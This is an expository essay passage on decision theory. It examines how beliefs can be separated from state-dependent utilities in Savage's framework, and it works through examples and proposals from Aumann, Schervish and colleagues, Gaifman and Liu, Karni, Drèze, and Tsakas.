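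Simplicity also doesn't favour a single convention. With finitely many states, we could instead assume that everyone considers them equally probable and let utilities vary between states. Baccelli notes that rescaling always makes this possible when no state is null. Suppose a husband gives his wife a 0.9 chance of surviving and would value money equally whether she lives or dies. We can describe him as giving her an even chance, with utilities of 1.8x if she lives and 0.2x if she dies. Beliefs are then as simple as they could be, but nobody would say that this describes what he actually believes. When the event doesn't affect how useful the prize is, the usual convention is more plausible for that reason, not because it is simple.

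### Savage's reply to Aumann

Baccelli reports that Savage responded by redescribing the outcomes. Mr Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these are different outcomes. Savage had dealt with the bathing suit and the tennis racket in the same way. Under this description, the cautious husband doesn't value one outcome in two ways, so he doesn't violate P4.

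Describing outcomes fully is a better defence of a fixed utility than appealing to simplicity. If the description of an outcome includes everything Mr Smith cares about, the state cannot change how much he values that outcome. A full description also fits his case, since having $50 as a widower is not the same as having $50 and a living wife.

Baccelli objects that one could always redescribe the outcomes so that no utility would count as state-dependent. No one could then violate P3 or P4. Savage could accept this if he regarded P3 and P4 as conditions on how to set up the measurement.

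Baccelli's other objection is more serious, and it also applies to the redescribed pumps. Savage has to stake the same prize on survival and on death, but nobody could offer Mr Smith "$100 and the operation has succeeded" if the operation fails. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show that Savage's derivation of probability needs only two outcomes that are available in every state and that the agent doesn't rank equally. But if every outcome specifies whether the operation succeeded, no outcome is available to Mr Smith in every state.

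## What counts as the same outcome in every state

To infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his bets, the theorist needs a prize that is worth as much to Smith if the operation succeeds as if it fails. Savage relies on constant acts to provide such prizes.

An act is constant in description if, for example, it pays "$100" in every state, and constant in value if what it gives is worth the same to the agent in every state. Savage's definition covers only constancy of description, but the theorist needs constancy of value. Gaifman and Liu point out that constancy in Savage's system is a condition on a group of acts rather than a property of a single act. The condition is that the agent's preference between any two acts in the group doesn't depend on which event occurs. An observer can check whether a group meets this condition, but more than one group can meet it.

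### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give an example with two such groups in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and these rates are the three states. The agent, here called Clara, can change money freely, so she doesn't mind which currency she receives if the amounts are worth the same at that day's rate. For the sums on offer, twice as many dollars are twice as good for her.

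An observer who works in dollars offers Clara a choice of three bets: $1 if the rate is 100, $1 if it is 125, or $1 if it is 150. She is indifferent among them. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must give each rate a probability of 1/3.

A second observer works in yen.

| | 100 yen to the dollar | 125 yen | 150 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in yen | ¥100 | ¥125 | ¥150 |
| ¥100 in dollars | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.67 |

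Clara would rather stake ¥100 on the rate of 100 than on either of the others, because ¥100 buys the most dollars at that rate. She is indifferent among ¥100 at a rate of 100, ¥125 at a rate of 125 and ¥150 at a rate of 150, since each of these is simply $1. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, her probabilities must satisfy

$$100\,q_1=125\,q_2=150\,q_3,\qquad q_1+q_2+q_3=1$$

They therefore stand in the ratio 15 : 12 : 10, which gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

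Both observers predict all of Clara's choices correctly. Take an act that pays d₁, d₂ and d₃ dollars at the three rates. The first observer values it at (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3 dollars. The second converts each payment into yen and gets

$$\tfrac{15}{37}\cdot 100\,d_1+\tfrac{12}{37}\cdot 125\,d_2+\tfrac{10}{37}\cdot 150\,d_3=\tfrac{1500}{37}\,(d_1+d_2+d_3)$$

This is always about 121.6 times the first observer's figure, so the two observers rank all acts the same way. Suppose Clara can have either $1 or ¥120, whatever the rate turns out to be. The first observer calculates that ¥120 is worth 98.7 cents on average, and the second calculates that $1 is worth ¥121.6 on average. Both expect her to take the dollar.

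Her choices also satisfy the postulates whether dollars or yen are treated as constant in value. She prefers more of either currency at every rate. She is indifferent about which rate to stake a given number of dollars on, whatever the number, and she always prefers to stake yen on the lowest rate. (Three states are too few for P6, but adding an endless series of coin tosses to the exchange rate would supply enough.) The postulates fail only if someone treats both currencies as constant. Clara prefers $1 to ¥120, but if she learned that the rate was 100 she would prefer the ¥120, which violates P3. An observer can therefore tell that the currencies aren't both constant in value, but not which one is, or whether either is.

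The observers disagree about something real. If Clara will spend her winnings on dinner in Chicago, where the menu is in dollars, a dollar buys her the same amount of food at every rate, and the natural reading of her bets is that she gives each rate a probability of 1/3. If she will eat in Tokyo, the natural reading is that she gives the three rates probabilities of 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703. She would make the same bets if she held the first beliefs and planned to eat in Chicago as she would if she held the second and planned to eat in Tokyo.

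Both readings could also be wrong. If Clara works for an American exporter, she might lose her job at a rate of 150, and a free dinner would then mean more to her than usual. A third observer could bet in casino chips that the casino redeems for $1, $2 or $3 at the three rates. If he treated a chip as equally valuable at every rate, he would get probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Changing the currency only rescales beliefs and utilities, as in the example of the downhearted husband.

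Schervish and colleagues conclude that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome. They accept that the right choice is sometimes clear. It is fairly clear in the case of the Clara who will eat in Chicago, but we know that from her dinner plans, not from her bets.

### Savage's small worlds

The small worlds that worried Savage involve the same phenomenon. In section 5.5 of his book, he imagined a man called Jones deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible will be much more use to Jones if he arranges a long vacation somewhere warm, but a simple table of the decision treats each option as having one certain outcome. That table is a small world. Each outcome in it is really an act in a larger "grand world", where what Jones gets from the car depends on further facts.

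An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort his probabilities. Jones thinks he has a 0.5 chance of going on the vacation. If he goes, there is a 0.75 chance of sunshine. The convertible is worth 5 to him on vacation if it is sunny and 1 if it is not, so its average value there is 4. It is worth 2 if he stays at home. A friend who hasn't considered any of this offers Jones bets with the convertible as the prize. A bet that he will go on the vacation is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to him, and a bet that he will stay at home is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the friend treats "a convertible" as an outcome of fixed value, she will conclude that Jones gives the vacation a probability of 2/3.

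In general, take two prizes, and let d(B) be how much better the first is than the second, on average, if event B occurs. If the small world satisfies the postulates, the probability it yields for B is

$$Q(B)=\frac{P(B)\,d(B)}{\sum_j P(B_j)\,d(B_j)}$$

The sum runs over all the events in the small world's table. Q matches Jones's actual probability P only if d is the same for every event he thinks possible. The friend would already need to know P to check this from Jones's choices.

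Savage attributed the discrepancy to the simplification, while Schervish and colleagues attribute it to a difference in which acts count as constant. Owning the convertible is a constant act in the friend's table but not in the larger one, where something like a drive in the sunshine counts as constant. The currency example favours their explanation, because the dollar observer and the yen observer have different probabilities even though they use the same three states and neither leaves out more than the other.

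If they are right, a larger table doesn't solve the problem by itself. It often helps, because anyone who includes Jones's vacation will notice that the car's value depends on it. But the larger table has its own outcomes, and whoever uses it has to assume that their value is fixed. A drive in the sunshine might be worth less to Jones if his daughter were ill at home.

### Redescribing the outcomes

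In the picnic example, Savage replaced the outcome of owning a bathing suit with a refreshing swim with friends, which is about equally good wherever it happens. But the theory then requires an act that provides the swim at every picnic site, including those with no water.

| Outcome | Can it occur in every state? | Is its value the same wherever it occurs? |
|---|---|---|
| She owns a bathing suit | Yes | No, it is useless without water |
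| She swims with her friends | Only where there is water | Roughly |
| She swims with her friends, together with a full description of the state | In one state only | Yes, because there is nothing to compare |

Gaifman and Liu find the same difficulty in Savage's omelet. The cook needs a constant act that makes a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. He may be able to imagine this, but he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary outcomes. They also describe a traveller who chooses to fly but whose flight is cancelled, so "arrived by plane" can't be his outcome in that state. As they report, Peter Fishburn noticed in 1970 that the outcomes possible in one state might have nothing in common with those possible in another, and he knew of no axiom system that allowed for this.

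Replacing each outcome with a sum of money that the cook likes equally well might avoid impossible omelets, since he can receive money whatever the egg is like. Gaifman and Liu reply that this gives up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods. The replacement also assumes that a sum of money has a fixed value, which is what Clara's observers disagreed about.

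The last row of the table takes redescription as far as it will go. If every outcome includes a full description of its state, no outcome can change its value between states. But each act's expected utility is then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(x_s,s)$$

where x_s is what the agent receives in state s. This is a state-dependent utility in different notation, and the same rescaling leaves the beliefs as undetermined as before.

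The agent's probabilities would be determined if the agent could also rank impossible acts. Suppose we ask the downhearted husband to consider bets that pay in money he would enjoy in the company of a living wife, even if the operation kills her. He gives her an even chance of surviving, so a bet that pays $100 of this kind is worth 50 to him whether it pays on her survival or on her death. He would be indifferent between the two bets, and we could correctly conclude that he gives each outcome a probability of one half.

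But nobody can offer him this bet, and he probably could not understand the question. (The mathematician Ethan Bolker objected to such rankings, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also criticizes Savage's framework for requiring agents to rank impossible acts.) If he did answer, he would probably think about how likely she is to die. Gaifman and Liu argue that people ordinarily work out their preferences from their beliefs and what they stand to gain, not the other way round. We can compare what he says about an ordinary bet with what he does, but we have only his word about an impossible one, so we might as well ask him for the probability directly.

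### How far redescription may go

Baccelli worries that redescribing outcomes could make P4 impossible to violate. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes a 1979 warning to the same effect by MacCrimmon and Larsson. The paper's own cases concern other conditions, but one of them, the pair of choices that Maurice Allais put forward against expected utility theory, shows clearly what can go wrong. In both choices, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

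| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. P2 forbids this, because the two choices differ only in what balls 12–100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same under both options. A defender of P2 can say that someone who turned down a certain 100 million and then drew ball 11 would feel special regret, so the 0 in the second row is really "nothing, with regret". The second and fourth rows then differ on ball 11, so P2 no longer applies.

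Baccelli and Mongin object that someone who takes the certain 100 million and then draws ball 5 also has something to regret, which the defender's table omits. They argue that P2 survives only because it no longer applies to the case, which does little to vindicate it. They add that the defender ignores the theories of regret that decision theorists have already developed. When Baccelli and Mongin apply such theories, they can preserve P2 or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

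Their complaint about empty success also applies to Savage's reply to Aumann. Under Savage's redescription, the cautious husband satisfies P4 only because nobody can stake either of the new outcomes on both events. The theorist still can't measure his beliefs, and she can no longer tell from a violation of P4 that her method doesn't work for him.

Philosophers have proposed rules for when a theorist may split an outcome in two. John Broome's rule is to do so if and only if it would be rational to prefer one of the resulting outcomes to the other. Under a rule that Lara Buchak draws from James Dreier's work, the split depends instead on whether the agent actually has such a preference. Baccelli and Mongin think the second rule is better, though it can be hard to establish that an agent distinguishes outcomes as the theorist does.

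Both rules allow Savage's redescription, since Mr Smith very much wants his wife to live and is rational to want this. Another husband might want the same thing but find $50 exactly as useful with or without his wife. His bets with a plain $50 would reveal his beliefs correctly, because the value of her life cancels out. The rules nevertheless require the theorist to split the $50 into two outcomes, one in which the wife lives and one in which she dies. This describes what the husband cares about more faithfully, but it leaves the theorist without a prize to stake on both events when measuring his beliefs.

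The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, had called this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret. Even so, it would be enough to let us measure Mr Smith's beliefs. If we stipulated that an extra dollar adds the same utility whether his wife lives or dies, his bets would fit only one probability. But this is the assumption of constant value again, made explicit, and it is false for the downhearted husband.

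Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, don't take the states and outcomes as given. Their agent ranks instructions such as "if the surveyor reports water at B, fund B, otherwise fund A". They prove that if her ranking satisfies certain axioms, some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities represents it. This approach is closer to how people think about decisions, but the states and outcomes aren't unique, and Blume and colleagues don't claim that the probabilities are. They also cite a result by Grabiszewski (2016) that in a finite problem almost any complete and transitive ranking fits expected utility theory under some choice of states and outcomes, provided it meets a monotonicity condition. An observer who can choose the outcomes freely therefore learns even less about belief than Clara's observers did.

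### Theories with fewer constant acts

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's states and outcomes but need far fewer constant acts. Two constant acts are enough for his derivation of probability, so they replace only his derivation of utility, which requires one for every outcome.

Suppose that the two constant acts give the cook nothing or $10, and assign these utilities of 0 and 1. His bets with the $10 show that he gives the sixth egg a 0.8 chance of being good. We then offer him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. He likes this exactly as much as getting $10 if the egg is good and two coin tosses both land heads, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The omelet therefore has a utility of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For any outcome a that is no better than the $10 and no worse than nothing,

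$$u(a)=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

where A is the event in which the cook gets a, and B is the part of A on which he would have to win the $10 to be equally well off. Similar formulas cover better and worse outcomes. At no point does he have to imagine a good omelet made with a rotten egg.

The tradeoff is that the method covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Gaifman and Liu consider this a minor limitation, because they think a theory of subjective decisions needs to handle only choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes.

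Gaifman and Liu's method removes the impossible acts, but it doesn't restore a unique belief. They assume that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. If Clara's constant acts give her nothing or $1, the method assigns each exchange rate a probability of 1/3. If they give her nothing or ¥100, it assigns the rates probabilities of 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703. Both pairs of constant acts meet all of Gaifman and Liu's conditions.

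They have reduced how much an observer must assume. She no longer needs every outcome to have a fixed value, only two outcomes whose difference in value is the same in every state. For Ana, these could be $100 for the school in the third village and no money for it. From Ana's bets with that prize, the observer infers that Ana gives water under A a probability of 0.6. The observer can then treat a pump for village B as two outcomes, depending on where the water is. If the water is under A, Ana likes the pump as much as the school's $100, so it has a utility of 1. If the water is under B, she likes a one-in-three chance of the pump as much as the $100, so it has a utility of 3. The observer has recovered both Ana's belief and the way her utility varies with the state, provided that the school's $100 is worth the same to Ana wherever the water is.

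## Evidence that can separate belief from utility

If Ana values $100 for the school equally wherever the water is, an observer can work out her beliefs and the rest of her utilities. But the observer can't tell from her choices whether she values it equally. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) quotes Savage's admission to Aumann that the problem was serious, though he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

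Later proposals can be tested by comparing Ana with a second donor, Bea. Ana is still 60 per cent confident in A, and a pump for village B is still worth 1 to her if the water is under A and 3 if it is under B. Bea's confidence in A is only one third, and a pump is worth the same to her wherever the water is. Both value a pump staked on B exactly twice as much as a pump staked on A, so they make the same bets with pumps. New evidence can separate belief from utility only if it distinguishes Ana from Bea.

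### Ranking prospects under stipulated probabilities

An observer can measure taste separately from belief by recording the agent's ordinary bets, then asking the agent to rank prospects using probabilities that the observer supplies. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a version of this method in 1983, and Baccelli sets out a stronger version by Karni and Schmeidler.

Ana's ordinary bets show that she likes a pump payable if the water is under A exactly as much as a coin toss for a pump payable if the water is under B. Let u_A and u_B be the value of a pump to her in the two states. Then

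$$P(A)\,u_A=\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(B)\,u_B$$

The observer then asks her to suppose that the water is equally likely to be under either village. She now values a pump delivered if the water is under A as much as a one-in-three chance of a pump delivered if it is under B, so u_A is a third of u_B. With this ratio, the equation makes A one and a half times as probable as B, which gives A a probability of 0.6. On the same supposition, Bea would instead be indifferent between staking a pump on A and staking it on B.

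In general, ordinary bets give the product of probability and utility in each state, the hypothetical rankings give the utility, and dividing the product by the utility gives the probability. The two sets of rankings must agree about each state taken alone. If Ana's ordinary bets show that she prefers a pump to a generator when the water is under B, her hypothetical answers must show this too.

The method depends on Ana's ability to set her own beliefs aside. Suppose Bea can't quite do this, and reasons as if A had a probability of 1/4 when the observer says "equally likely". She would then give the same answer as Ana, because 1/4 equals 3/4 × 1/3. The 1983 version uses only rankings under one fixed set of probabilities, and according to Baccelli such rankings don't determine a unique belief.

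Karni and Schmeidler therefore also ask for comparisons between prospects with different probabilities. In one, the water is certainly under A and village B gets a pump. In the other, the water is certainly under B and the village has a one-in-three chance of a pump. If the donors don't otherwise mind where the water is, Ana is indifferent and Bea prefers the first prospect. Bea would answer this way even if she couldn't properly imagine equal chances, because the water's location is certain in both prospects.

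Nobody can offer either donor this choice. Baccelli distinguishes three cases. If the stipulated probabilities match Ana's own, her ranking is an ordinary choice. If two prospects share different probabilities, it is a choice she would make if she had different beliefs. But comparing a prospect in which water is certainly under A with one in which it is certainly under B is an impossible choice, because no one acts on two conflicting beliefs at once. Each prospect is still possible by itself, which makes the question easier to understand than Savage's question about a prize that includes a living wife even if the operation kills her.

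The force of this objection depends on what a preference is. Ana has no preference between the two prospects if a preference is a disposition to choose, but she may well have one if it is a judgement about which would be better. People often make such judgements, as when a widower says he would rather have lost his house than his wife. Schervish and colleagues also let the agent compare lotteries in different states, so their method has the same difficulty.

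Hypothetical rankings can also show why an event is null. If the devastated husband supposes that his wife has died, he still doesn't care about money. Another man might ignore bets on his wife's death only because he is certain that she will live, and he would care about money under the same supposition. We can therefore attribute the devastated husband's indifference to his desires, but we still don't know how probable he thinks his wife's death is.

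### Acts that change the probabilities

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for the missing evidence in people who can influence the event they are betting on. His example is an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. Drèze argued that the archer's influence can make his beliefs easier to measure, even though he can miss on purpose if a bet pays him for missing.

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, examines this idea using a manager, here called Maya. By talking to a colleague, she can give his employee any chance of promotion between 1/4 and 3/4. The observer sees her bets but not the conversation. Suppose that a dollar is worth 1 to her if the employee gets the promotion and 2 if he doesn't. A bet that pays her $x on promotion and $y otherwise is worth

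$$v(x,y)=\max_{1/4\,\le\,p\,\le\,3/4}\bigl[\,p\,x+(1-p)\,2y\,\bigr]$$

If x is more than 2y, she recommends the employee as strongly as she can. An extra dollar if he is promoted is then worth 0.75 to her, and an extra dollar if he is not is worth 0.5, so she would exchange $2 if he is promoted for $3 if he is not. If x is less than 2y, she argues against him. An extra dollar if he is promoted is then worth 0.25, and an extra dollar if he is not is worth 1.5, so she would need $6 if he is promoted to make up for losing $1 if he is not.

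Maya's rate of exchange jumps when x is twice y, because at that point she is indifferent to whether he gets the promotion. The observer can infer that $20 with the promotion is as good for her as $10 without it. From this and the two rates, the observer can calculate that she can raise the probability to 3/4 or lower it to 1/4. If Maya also cared about the promotion for its own sake, the jumps would not all come at the same ratio, but the observer could work out the strength of this preference by comparing several of them.

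This works because rescaling beliefs and utilities, as with Mr Smith's bets, preserves the ranking of acts only if K, the probability-weighted average of the factors, is the same for every act. If the agent's actions change the probabilities, they usually change K too, and then rescaling changes her ranking. With two states, K stays the same only if both factors are equal, in which case rescaling leaves her beliefs unchanged.

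Drèze and Aldo Rustichini claimed that an agent's beliefs are fully determined if and only if she thinks she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that this isn't enough when there are three states. Suppose that three candidates are competing for one job. Maya can raise or lower the second candidate's chance, but the first and the third always have equal chances. If each of those has a chance of p, and we choose factors of 1/2, 1 and 3/2, then

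$$K=\tfrac{1}{2}\,p+(1-2p)+\tfrac{3}{2}\,p=1$$

whatever p is. Maya's bets therefore also fit a manager who always thinks the third candidate three times as likely as the first, and to whom money is worth twice as much if the first candidate gets the job and two thirds as much if the third does. To rule this out, Maya must be able to produce at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, which means that none of those sets is a weighted sum of the others.

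The observer also has to assume that the agent loses no utility by influencing the event. Baccelli gives an example of a manager who can settle one promotion herself, losing 20 units of utility if she makes it certain, and who can't affect another promotion, which has an even chance. If the prize is $100, she prefers to bet on the promotion she controls, since 100 − 20 is more than 50. If the bets pay $50 for a win and $40 for a loss, she prefers the other bet, which is worth 45. Betting on the promotion she controls is worth only 40, because she would rather lose the bet than make the promotion certain and get 50 − 20. These preferences violate Savage's P4, as the cautious husband's bets do, although money is worth the same to her whoever gets promoted.

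Even when the method succeeds, it may not identify the belief we want to know. Maya's bets reveal that she gives the employee a 3/4 chance if she supports him and a 1/4 chance if she opposes him. He may want to know what she thinks his chances are if she does neither, which can't be inferred from either number. Baccelli concludes that Drèze has replaced one identification problem with another. The objection matters less when the agent has little influence, because the probabilities she can bring about are then close together.

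Drèze's method works only if a person has some influence over the event their belief is about. Mr Smith can't affect the operation and Ana can't move groundwater, so the method can't measure either person's beliefs.

### Choices before and after new information

News need not make Ana's and Bea's choices differ. Suppose the surveyor again reports signs of water at B, and Bea agrees with Ana that such a report had a 0.2 chance if the water is under A and a 0.7 chance if it is under B. Ana's confidence in A again falls to 0.3, so a pump staked on A is worth 0.3 to her and one staked on B is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Bea's confidence in A falls from 1/3 to 1/8, so the two bets are worth 1/8 and 7/8 to her. Both donors now value the bet on B seven times as much as the bet on A, so their choices still match.

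But the donors disagree about how likely the report was. Ana expected it with a probability of 0.4 and Bea with a probability of about 0.53. The economist Jay Lu used this kind of difference in 2019. As Tsakas describes Lu's method, the observer watches many choices that an agent makes after receiving separate pieces of information. The observer works out the overall probability of each signal from the frequency of the choices. The observer either knows the chance of each signal in each state or, if the agent receives two signals of different quality, infers it from the choices.

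Suppose Ana bets on many pairs of villages, starting with the same beliefs each time, and gets a private report on each pair. She stakes a pump on B if the report mentions signs of water there, and on A otherwise. If she chooses B 40 per cent of the time, the observer can find p, her initial confidence in A, by solving 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.4, which gives p = 0.6.

This calculation assumes that reports arrive as often as she expects. Suppose the water really is under A in 60 per cent of the pairs and Bea is too pessimistic about A. She would receive the same reports as Ana and make the same choices, and the observer would wrongly conclude that her confidence in A is 0.6. The method is therefore most convincing for people with a lot of experience and feedback. It can't be used for a single case, such as Mrs Smith's operation. Tsakas mentions hiring, loan approvals and medical advice as applications.

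Karni combines information with actions. His agent plans what to do and which bet to take for each possible observation. For example, a patient might see the result of a cholesterol test before deciding whether to diet and which insurance to buy.

Karni's method relies on finding bets that compensate exactly for what happens. Suppose that a payment of r thousand dollars has a utility of r to the patient if he stays healthy and r/2 − 5 if he has a heart attack. Dieting would cut his risk from 0.4 to 0.2 after a bad test result and from 0.1 to 0.05 after a good one. Without insurance, a heart attack would lower his utility by 5, so the reduction in risk raises his expected utility by 1 after a bad result and 0.25 after a good one. If the unpleasantness of dieting lowers his utility by 0.5, he diets only after a bad result.

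Now suppose he has a policy that pays $10,000 after a heart attack. He is equally well off with or without the attack, so the diet has no benefit and he dislikes it just as much after either test result. An observer can therefore look for policies under which the test result doesn't affect how he ranks his actions. Another such policy pays $5,000 if he stays healthy and $20,000 if he has an attack, giving him a utility of 5 either way.

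Replacing the first policy with the second raises his utility by 5 whatever happens, and costs $5,000 if he is healthy and $10,000 if he isn't. The observer can therefore infer that an extra dollar is worth half as much to him after a heart attack. If he has had a bad result and isn't dieting, he would exchange $3 payable after a heart attack for $1 payable if he stays healthy. Someone who assumed that money is equally valuable in both states would conclude that he thinks his risk is 0.25, but correcting for the difference in value gives 0.4.

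This gives a choice-based test of the convention in Savage's theory that Karni objected to. If a fixed sum of money has the same utility in every state, it will have the same effect on the agent's plans as these insurance policies. But the test assumes that information changes beliefs and does not change tastes. If a frightening result also made the diet feel less unpleasant, even a fully insured patient would be more willing to diet after that result, and the observer would reject the right policy.

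Money must also be able to compensate for the event. Karni accepts that there may be no policy that does this, and perhaps no sum would leave Mr Smith as well off without his wife. Uniqueness also requires that the agent's actions affect the probabilities, so this method, like Drèze's, can't distinguish Ana from Bea.

### A proxy for the state

Tsakas looks for what he calls a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the first but doesn't matter to the agent once she knows the first. Unlike Drèze's method, this one also works for a fact that is already settled.

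Suppose that there may be sandstone near Ana's two villages, and that she doesn't care about sandstone except as a clue to where the water is. The observer first offers her bets on sandstone that count only if the water is under A. A pump is worth 1 to her in that state with or without sandstone, so these bets correctly show that she would give sandstone a probability of 0.8 if the water were under A. Bets that count only if the water is under B give 0.2 in the same way, because every pump is then worth 3. Finally, suppose that Ana knows and accepts a published estimate that sites like this one have sandstone 56 per cent of the time. If p is her probability for water under A, then

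$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.56$$

and p is 0.6.

The observer obtains the first two probabilities from bets and assumes the third, which ordinary bets on sandstone couldn't reveal. A pump staked on sandstone is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.72 to Ana, and one staked on no sandstone is worth 1.08. An observer who inferred her probability of sandstone directly from these bets would get 0.4. If Bea agrees with Ana about how sandstone and water are related, she really does give sandstone a probability of 0.4, and her bets would look the same as Ana's.

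The published figure therefore separates the two donors, because Ana can accept 56 per cent without changing any of her beliefs and Bea can't. If the observer announced the figure and Bea believed it, she might raise her confidence in water under A to 0.6, and the observer would then have changed the belief he was trying to measure. It is safer to use a figure the agent already knew, but she must also think that it applies to this case. A wife may know that half of all men carry a certain gene and still have reasons to think that her husband carries it.

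Tsakas compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics. An economist who wants to know how much schooling raises earnings can't just compare people with more and less schooling, because ambitious people may get more schooling and also earn more for other reasons. She might instead use the distance from a person's childhood home to the nearest college. This distance is a suitable instrument if it affects how much schooling people get and affects their earnings only through schooling. Similarly, a proxy must be related to the state, and the agent must have no stake in it except through the state. In each case, the researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

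Like an instrument that barely affects schooling, a proxy that is barely related to the state gives unreliable results. If Ana's two conditional probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, an overall figure of 0.51 would again give p = 0.6, but an error of one percentage point in that figure would change p by ten points. With 0.8 and 0.2, the same error changes p by less than two points.

Tsakas's main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is equally valuable to her in both cases, she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. Her indifference would also fit a probability of 0.1 if money were worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he didn't.

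A woman knows that her husband has a 0.5 chance of receiving an experimental drug in a clinical trial and will otherwise get a placebo. If he recovered, she would think there was a 0.8 chance that he had received the drug, and if he didn't, a 0.4 chance. If p is her probability that he will recover, then 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 0.25.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
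| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

But the trial itself has raised his chances of recovery. To find what she would have believed without it, we look only at the placebo row, where he recovers with a probability of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. The sandstone needs no such correction, because asking Ana about it doesn't move the water. If we had wrongly treated the sandstone like the drug and looked only at cases without it, we would have calculated her confidence in A as about 0.27 instead of 0.6.

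If no suitable fact is available, Tsakas suggests creating one. The observer collects experts' predictions about the husband and puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. He then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that don't represent any prediction. Suppose he draws a green ball and tells the wife that half of the green balls represent real predictions. He asks how likely she would think it is that this ball represents a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't.

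If her answers are 0.6 and 1/3, the same calculation as before gives recovery a probability of 0.625, which includes the encouragement she took from the green ball. Given that the ball was blank, the probability is 0.625 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.5, which is what she believed before the draw. She must not be able to work out from the share of real predictions how many experts expected a recovery. If she could, even a blank ball would come with good news.

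The wife doesn't need to know how reliable the experts are, and once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no obvious reason to care whether the ball was blank. But she must be good at conditional reasoning, which many people aren't. Tsakas accepts that updating errors and complex questions are practical problems. He can use her bets to check that the proxy is related to her husband's recovery, provided she has no separate stake in the proxy. But the bets can't confirm that she has no such stake, that she accepts the overall probability, or that a blank ball leaves her original belief unchanged.

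### Asking for the probability

The statistician Morris DeGroot took a more direct approach in his 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*. He started from judgements that one event is at least as likely as another, without deriving them from bets. To turn these judgements into numbers, he assumed that the person can also compare events with the result of a uniform random process, such as a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle. Ana says that water under A is exactly as likely as the pointer stopping in a marked section covering 60 per cent of the circle, so her probability is 0.6. Bea chooses a section covering a third of the circle, so her probability is 1/3.

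There is no prize, so it doesn't matter what a pump is worth. Once we know the probability, we can use ordinary bets to find how utility varies with the state. The method assumes that Ana knows her own beliefs and reports them honestly. Mr Smith, for example, might overstate his wife's chances in order to comfort her.

Paying people for accuracy avoids this problem only by bringing back the original one. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed amount minus a penalty proportional to the square of the error. Tsakas shows that a risk-neutral person reports her true probability under this rule only if money is worth the same to her in every state. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when her husband recovers, the odds she reports for recovery will be twice her true odds, because she wants to be paid more in that case.

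Baccelli notes that economists share Savage's wish to find the beliefs that people are ready to act on. These can differ from the beliefs people state, as when a pundit announces that a recession is certain but keeps all his savings in shares. This is a good reason to compare what people say with what they do, but not to ignore what they say. Hypothetical rankings also depend on what people say, and Ana finds it harder to compare two possible worlds with different water under them than to say how confident she is. The advantage of Karni and Schmeidler's method is that it combines her answers with real bets, but we could do the same with DeGroot's method.

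### Whether there is an actual belief to find

These methods can have different aims. Tsakas distinguishes researchers who assume that a person has an actual belief, which a measurement can get wrong, from those who treat probability as a parameter in a model of choices. On the second view, "0.6 with a pump worth more at B" and "one third with a pump worth the same everywhere" are two summaries of the same bets. Tsakas thinks people have actual beliefs, but he notes that his theorem doesn't require this assumption. Someone who rejects it can define the agent's belief as the probability that Tsakas's method produces.

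A summary of an agent's bets is enough to predict more bets of the same kind, but it can fail once the agent can also influence the event. Karni warns that an insurer who attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to a customer may offer a policy that the customer is happy to buy but that removes his reason to take precautions. Those beliefs and utilities would have fitted every choice the customer made before he could influence the event.

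Ana and Bea also differ in ways unrelated to bets. If the villagers asked them where to dig, Ana would say A and Bea would say B. Someone who treats belief as a summary of choices between bets can reply that advice is also behaviour and add it to the data. But then belief no longer summarizes only those choices, and a probability that fits all of the bets can still be wrong. Much of the dispute is then about which evidence to count.

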